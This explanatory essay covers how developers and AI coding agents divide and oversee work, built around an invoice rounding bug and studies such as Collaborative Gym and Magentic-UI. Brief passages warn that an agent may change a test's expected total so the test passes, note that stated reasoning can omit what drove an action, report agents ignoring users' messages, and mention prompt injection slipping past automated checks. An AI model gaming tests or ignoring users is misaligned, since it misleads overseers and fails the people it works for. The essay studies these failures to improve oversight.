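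| Write the patch | Green | Green: can point to code worth reusing | Green | Green: writes it faster |
| Test it | Yellow: may test for the wrong total | Yellow: can check the expected total | Yellow: has time for only a few cases | Yellow: can test many |
| Approve the merge | Yellow: may overlook its own mistakes | Orange: must give permission | Yellow: may not read closely | Yellow: can warn about risky changes |

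Agents can often reproduce a bug when they have everything they need. Aragon Research's *Google Unveils Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* describes how CodeMender, Google's agent for fixing security flaws, confirms a suspected flaw by building a working attack in an isolated environment. But the invoice bug may depend on data the agent can't reach. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work, it did so to get credentials or access in 12% of cases and diagnostic information or test results in 21%.

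Finding the cause and writing the patch are rated green. In six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code, according to Google DeepMind (2025). That count excludes failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Everyday use is better evidence. By September 2026, AI was making 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on self-improving AI.

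The right fix can depend on something outside the code, such as whether the customer's tax authority requires rounding the tax on each item or only on the total. Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops.

CodeMender checks its own patches for new faults, but an agent that has misunderstood which total is correct will write the same misunderstanding into its tests. Having a second copy of the model check the work helps less than it seems to, because copies of one model tend to share errors (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

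The orange cell records a rule about permission. AI generates 75% of Google's new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

The three requirements follow from these pairs. The developer must be able to observe which invoice the agent used to reproduce the bug and which total it treated as correct, and to predict that it will ask before picking a rounding rule. Her answer must change the tests as well as the patch. In the other direction, the agent's warnings must reach her before she approves the merge.

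### The same job as a plain division

A designer who followed Fitts would probably have the agent reproduce the bug, find the cause, and write and test the patch, while the developer would choose the fix and approve the merge. This plan is sensible and matches the table on who should normally do each task.

But suppose the customer's country requires rounding on each item, and the agent reproduces the bug with an invoice from a country that rounds only the total. The agent then asks the developer to choose a rule for the wrong country. She answers correctly for that country, the patch passes its tests, and she approves it. The customer's invoice is still wrong, even though the agent and the developer have each done their assigned tasks.

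The yellow pair in the first row would have led the designer to show the developer the test invoice. The division gives no reason to do so, because reproducing the bug is the agent's job. It also gives no reason to have the agent help with approval, for instance by listing past invoices whose totals the patch would change.

Good developers might catch the mistake without either method, since code review software already shows them the patch and its tests. The table's advantage is therefore modest on a job this familiar. It would probably help more in fields without an established habit of review.

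### Do people and agents do better together?

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct comparison. It describes a workspace that a person and an agent can both edit, where either can act or send a message at any time. Ninety-nine people completed 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks, with an agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers compared each result with what a fully autonomous agent produced from the same opening request.

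| Task | Joint result preferred | 95% confidence interval | Satisfaction with the collaboration (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a trip | 86% | 76–96% | 3.8 |
| Analyse a table of data | 74% | 62–86% | 4.1 |
| Write the related-work section of a research paper | 66% | 53–79% | 3.1 |

People judged work they had helped to produce, which may have made them generous. The autonomous agent also never learned what they told the collaborative agent during the task. The two kinds of agent do differ this way in real use, but the difference means the experiment mostly shows the value of knowing what the person wants. The collaborative agent's lead was largest for travel, where much depends on taste.

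Collaboration could also lower completion rates. In a second set of trials, a language model played the user and each team had 30 steps. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the autonomous agent finished 99% of its travel plans and the collaborative one only 68%. Adding a stage in which the collaborative agent decided whether to act, send a message or wait raised its completion rate to 94%, and its finished plans scored 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for the autonomous agent. But with GPT-4o, the same addition left completion almost unchanged, at about 74%.

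In 46% of the cases where teams failed, the agent had ignored the user's messages, much as the cooking agents that Biswas and colleagues studied ignored people's offers of onions.

Shao and colleagues also kept the agent the same and changed only the rules of interaction. For each of two tasks, 20 professionals tried the normal version, which let them step in at any time, and one that forced them to take turns with the agent. Seventy per cent preferred the normal version for both tasks, although it raised task scores by only 0.02 to 0.03. Being able to step in freely seems to have improved their experience more than their results.

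In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested a Microsoft prototype agent on 162 research questions from the GAIA benchmark. The agent answered 30% correctly alone and 52% with a simulated user, played by a language model that had a person's notes on how to solve each question. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks, but the user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks because the agent had none. The agent's questions therefore can't account for all of the 22-point gain.

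All these agents ran on models from 2024 or early 2025. Mozannar and colleagues list an autonomous system that had already scored 80% on GAIA's test questions by July 2025, which leaves much less room for a person's skill to improve such answers. A more capable model still has no access to preferences the user hasn't stated, so the travel result is likely to hold for longer.

### Observing plans, records and reasoning

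Magentic-UI shows the user a plan in ordinary language, the agent's actions under each step, and a live view of its browser. Twelve people each used it to run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and pricing aquarium tickets. Several found the plans or the agent's reasoning too wordy, and many relied on screenshots. One said it was hard to work out what the agent had done without having watched it at the time. Another noticed that the ticket prices came from an unofficial website but accepted the answer anyway, so making the problem observable did not get the person to act on it.

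Summaries help people who were not watching, but agents often write poor ones or none. Shao and colleagues labelled the errors in their 150 sessions with people and found that 65% of the sessions contained communication failures, such as working without telling the user or summarizing an action inadequately. Forty per cent contained failures of situational awareness, such as repeating a question the user had already answered.

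A complete record of actions avoids the omissions of a summary, but a list of 400 commands won't show the developer which ones followed from her decision about rounding. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that records need links from sources to claims and from approvals to effects. In the invoice example, links could connect the rounding rule in the patch to the developer's answer, and that answer to the tax guidance she relied on.

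Developers should treat the agent's stated reasoning with more caution, because the model generates it like any other text and it can leave out whatever determined the action. If the agent writes that it checked the tax rules, the developer should look in the record for the page it opened. Stated reasoning is still useful for finding misunderstandings. If the agent writes "all customers are in Germany" when some are elsewhere, the developer can see the mistake, whether or not the sentence explains the agent's later choices.

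The developer also needs to see any changes to the tests. Huxiu warns that AI systems exploit loopholes when a measure stands in for the real goal. An agent that has to make a test pass could simply change the total that the test expects.

### Predicting what the agent will do

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different patches. One Magentic-UI participant was uneasy about a non-deterministic process acting on their behalf. The developer can accept different code from each run, as long as every run leaves the rounding rule to her.

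Small changes in an agent's instructions can also change its behaviour. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that did not know they shared a note store with another agent. An ordinary instruction about workflow strongly affected whether they left useful notes. Without it, three quarters of the agents running on GPT-6 Astra never wrote down their part of the work after finding the store empty. In a repeat of the experiment with a second implementation, the rate for a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, was 28 percentage points lower. A developer's experience with an agent may therefore stop being a reliable guide when someone rewrites its instructions or moves it to different software.

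She also has to know when the agent will ask for clarification. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it can detect some of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

Magentic-UI's agent follows a simpler rule, asking for help only after trying other ways to finish. This keeps interruptions rare but would fail on the invoice bug, because the agent could write a working patch with the wrong rounding method without getting stuck, and so never ask. A better rule would specify which decisions require asking, for example "ask before changing what a customer pays". The designer could test it by running the agent on the same bug 20 times and counting how often it asked.

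Elapsed time can also help people predict trouble. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its unsuccessful runs took 237. A user who knows this can check on a run that is taking unusually long.

### Interrupting, editing and undoing

In field data from Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. With experience, people seem to move from checking every action beforehand to stepping in when something looks wrong. But the people who reached 750 sessions may already have been different from those who gave up, so experience may not explain the whole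 change.

The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction. Such interruptions help only if the agent uses the information. Magentic-UI's participants readily edited the agent's plan before it started work, mostly to add their own preferences, but had mixed success making changes while it was running. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four of the 12 participants wanted to change a finished step and have the agent continue from there.

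Programmers can usually undo a change to code, because their software keeps every earlier version, but they can't always undo the code's effects. If a company merges the wrong rounding rule and sends out 10,000 invoices, restoring the old code won't recall them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, but it judged each action separately and could not see what followed.

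Magentic-UI decides whether to request approval for an action based on whether it can be undone. Its programmers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible, and a language model judges the "possibly" cases. Study participants wanted to approve payments, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

Too many requests for approval make people careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, leaving the agent to look for another way. In the company's tests, it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. The programmer Simon Willison agreed it was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still have missed 11% of cases. He worried more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

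In coactive design terms, software has taken over a supporting role from the developer, who therefore sees fewer of the agent's actions. The designer should check whether the developer still knows enough to approve the merge.

Directability also covers the agent's influence on the person. Several Magentic-UI participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get them all at once. In the invoice example, the agent could ask about the customer's country and the rounding rule in one message. It could later warn the developer that the patch changes the totals of 3,000 old invoices, which would give her a specific reason to read the patch closely.

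### Levels based on the user's role

Researchers have proposed new autonomy scales for agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts these scales by whether they rate the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The table below applies them to the invoice bug.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
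|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer plans the work, and the agent helps when she wants it |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the steps, and she can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks her which rounding rule to use |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a rule and asks her to confirm the merge |
| 5 | Observer | The agent fixes and merges everything; she can read its log or shut it off |

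This scale addresses some of the older criticism of levels. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a highly capable agent can still work at level 2. They also describe the controls that come with each level, most of which the ten-level scale left to the designer. At level 3, for example, the developer can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take over.

A single level still doesn't fit every row of the bug table. The developer is a consultant on the choice of fix, an approver of the merge, and little more than an observer while the agent writes the patch. The designer could give each row its own level, but the levels would not show that the developer has to see the test invoice. They also describe how the user oversees the agent, so they can't describe an agent that checks the developer's approval.

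*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) comes somewhat closer to the interdependence analysis table. Its five levels are based on separate questions about who carries out a task, who breaks it down, who starts it and who may change how the partners work together. These questions define authority better than the table's colours do, but they don't cover what each party could contribute to the other's work.

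The user-role scale is more useful than interdependence tables to an organization that has to approve many agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale and requires stricter controls at higher levels. Such a policy would be hard to base on hundreds of separate tables.

Feng and colleagues also propose a test that could supply data for the table. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it misses a target success rate, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. Suppose an agent fixes 82 of 100 bugs alone, 84 with approvals and 93 with advice. If the target is 90, it gets level 3. This test measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability, although the researchers want to keep capability and autonomy separate. The person's notes may be more useful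 than the level. If they show that most of the advice concerned the choice of fix, the evaluator would know to colour that row yellow.

### When the agent can do every row

If an agent can reproduce any bug, find its cause, fix it and test the result at least as well as a person, the developer's skills are no longer necessary. But the company may still require her permission, she may know things about the purpose of the work that nobody has written down, and an extra check may catch a rare mistake.

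The table can record all of this, but most of its rows would add little, so a short list of the decisions that need a person might serve nearly as well. That list would change over time. Once the company writes down its rounding rules, for example, the agent can fix the next rounding bug without asking, and the developer's knowledge matters only where the instructions have a gap.

Agents had not reached this point in late 2026. In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. In those changes, people set the direction, corrected the agent over several rounds or rewrote central parts of the code. Huxiu explains that the other 11.9% were proposed changes with fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so some of these may also have involved guidance.

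A more skilled agent would still need people to give it a purpose by setting the direction, but it should need them to rewrite code less often. The 88% figure combines both kinds of contribution. It also counts help that the agent might have succeeded without. The figure is good evidence that joint work was still normal at a leading laboratory, but it doesn't show how much of that work was hard interdependence.

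The figure may also soon be out of date. In November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on its users' hardest tasks doubled.

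Hard dependence can also reverse direction. A developer who hasn't traced a bug herself for two years may no longer be able to, and her cell for finding the cause would go from yellow to orange or red. She would then depend on the agent for the explanation she needs to approve its work. The approval cell would stay orange because the company still requires her permission, so it would not show that she can no longer judge the patch. A designer can show this by splitting the last row into one for judging whether the patch is safe and one for authorizing the merge.

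### Hundreds of agents

Interdependence analysis is also hard to apply to large teams. Developers now run hundreds of agents on a single problem, and Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika expect advanced AI to take the form of societies of agents and people (*Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, 2026). If the table has one column for each member as performer and another for each member who could support that performer, a team of 300 would need 90,000 columns. Grouping the members into five roles, such as developer, coordinator, investigator, programmer and tester, reduces this to 25.

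Grouping works well when the members of a role are interchangeable and work separately, such as 100 investigators each searching a different part of the program. But it can hide failures with a common cause. Three testers that each catch 80% of faulty patches would together miss less than 1% if they failed independently, but could miss as many as 20% if they were copies of one model. The designer should record which model fills each role, and consider using different models to write and test the patch.

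Agents can also come to depend on each other in unplanned ways. In the shared-memory experiment, agents that saw another agent's entry in a list went on to read such an entry in 213 of 215 trials, and in 280 of 286 trials of the repeat. The pairs succeeded only through that store. A table drawn up beforehand would have omitted this dependence, because the designers had told each agent that the store was for its own convenience. On the invoice bug, one investigator's mistaken note about tax rules could mislead every programmer who read it. Engineers can find such links by recording which agents read and write what, and then add them to the table.

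Roles don't show the order in which agents work, and that order also affects the result. *COOP²* (2026) traced teams of language-model agents that gathered resources in a simulated world. Agents that had to speak in a fixed order made better-aligned choices, but they spent more time waiting and tended to follow whoever spoke first. Agents that never communicated got more done in the same period, though the smaller models often collected wood instead of working towards more valuable materials.

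An agent's level of autonomy also affects how it works with other agents. Feng and colleagues point out that a team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it. They recommend mixing levels or using many collaborative agents.

People are the scarcest members of such a team. If each of 300 agents asks one question an hour that takes a minute to answer, answering them will take five people working full time. A coordinating agent could combine duplicate questions and answer routine ones. The developer would then need to see which questions it had answered for her and be able to change an answer before hundreds of agents acted on it.
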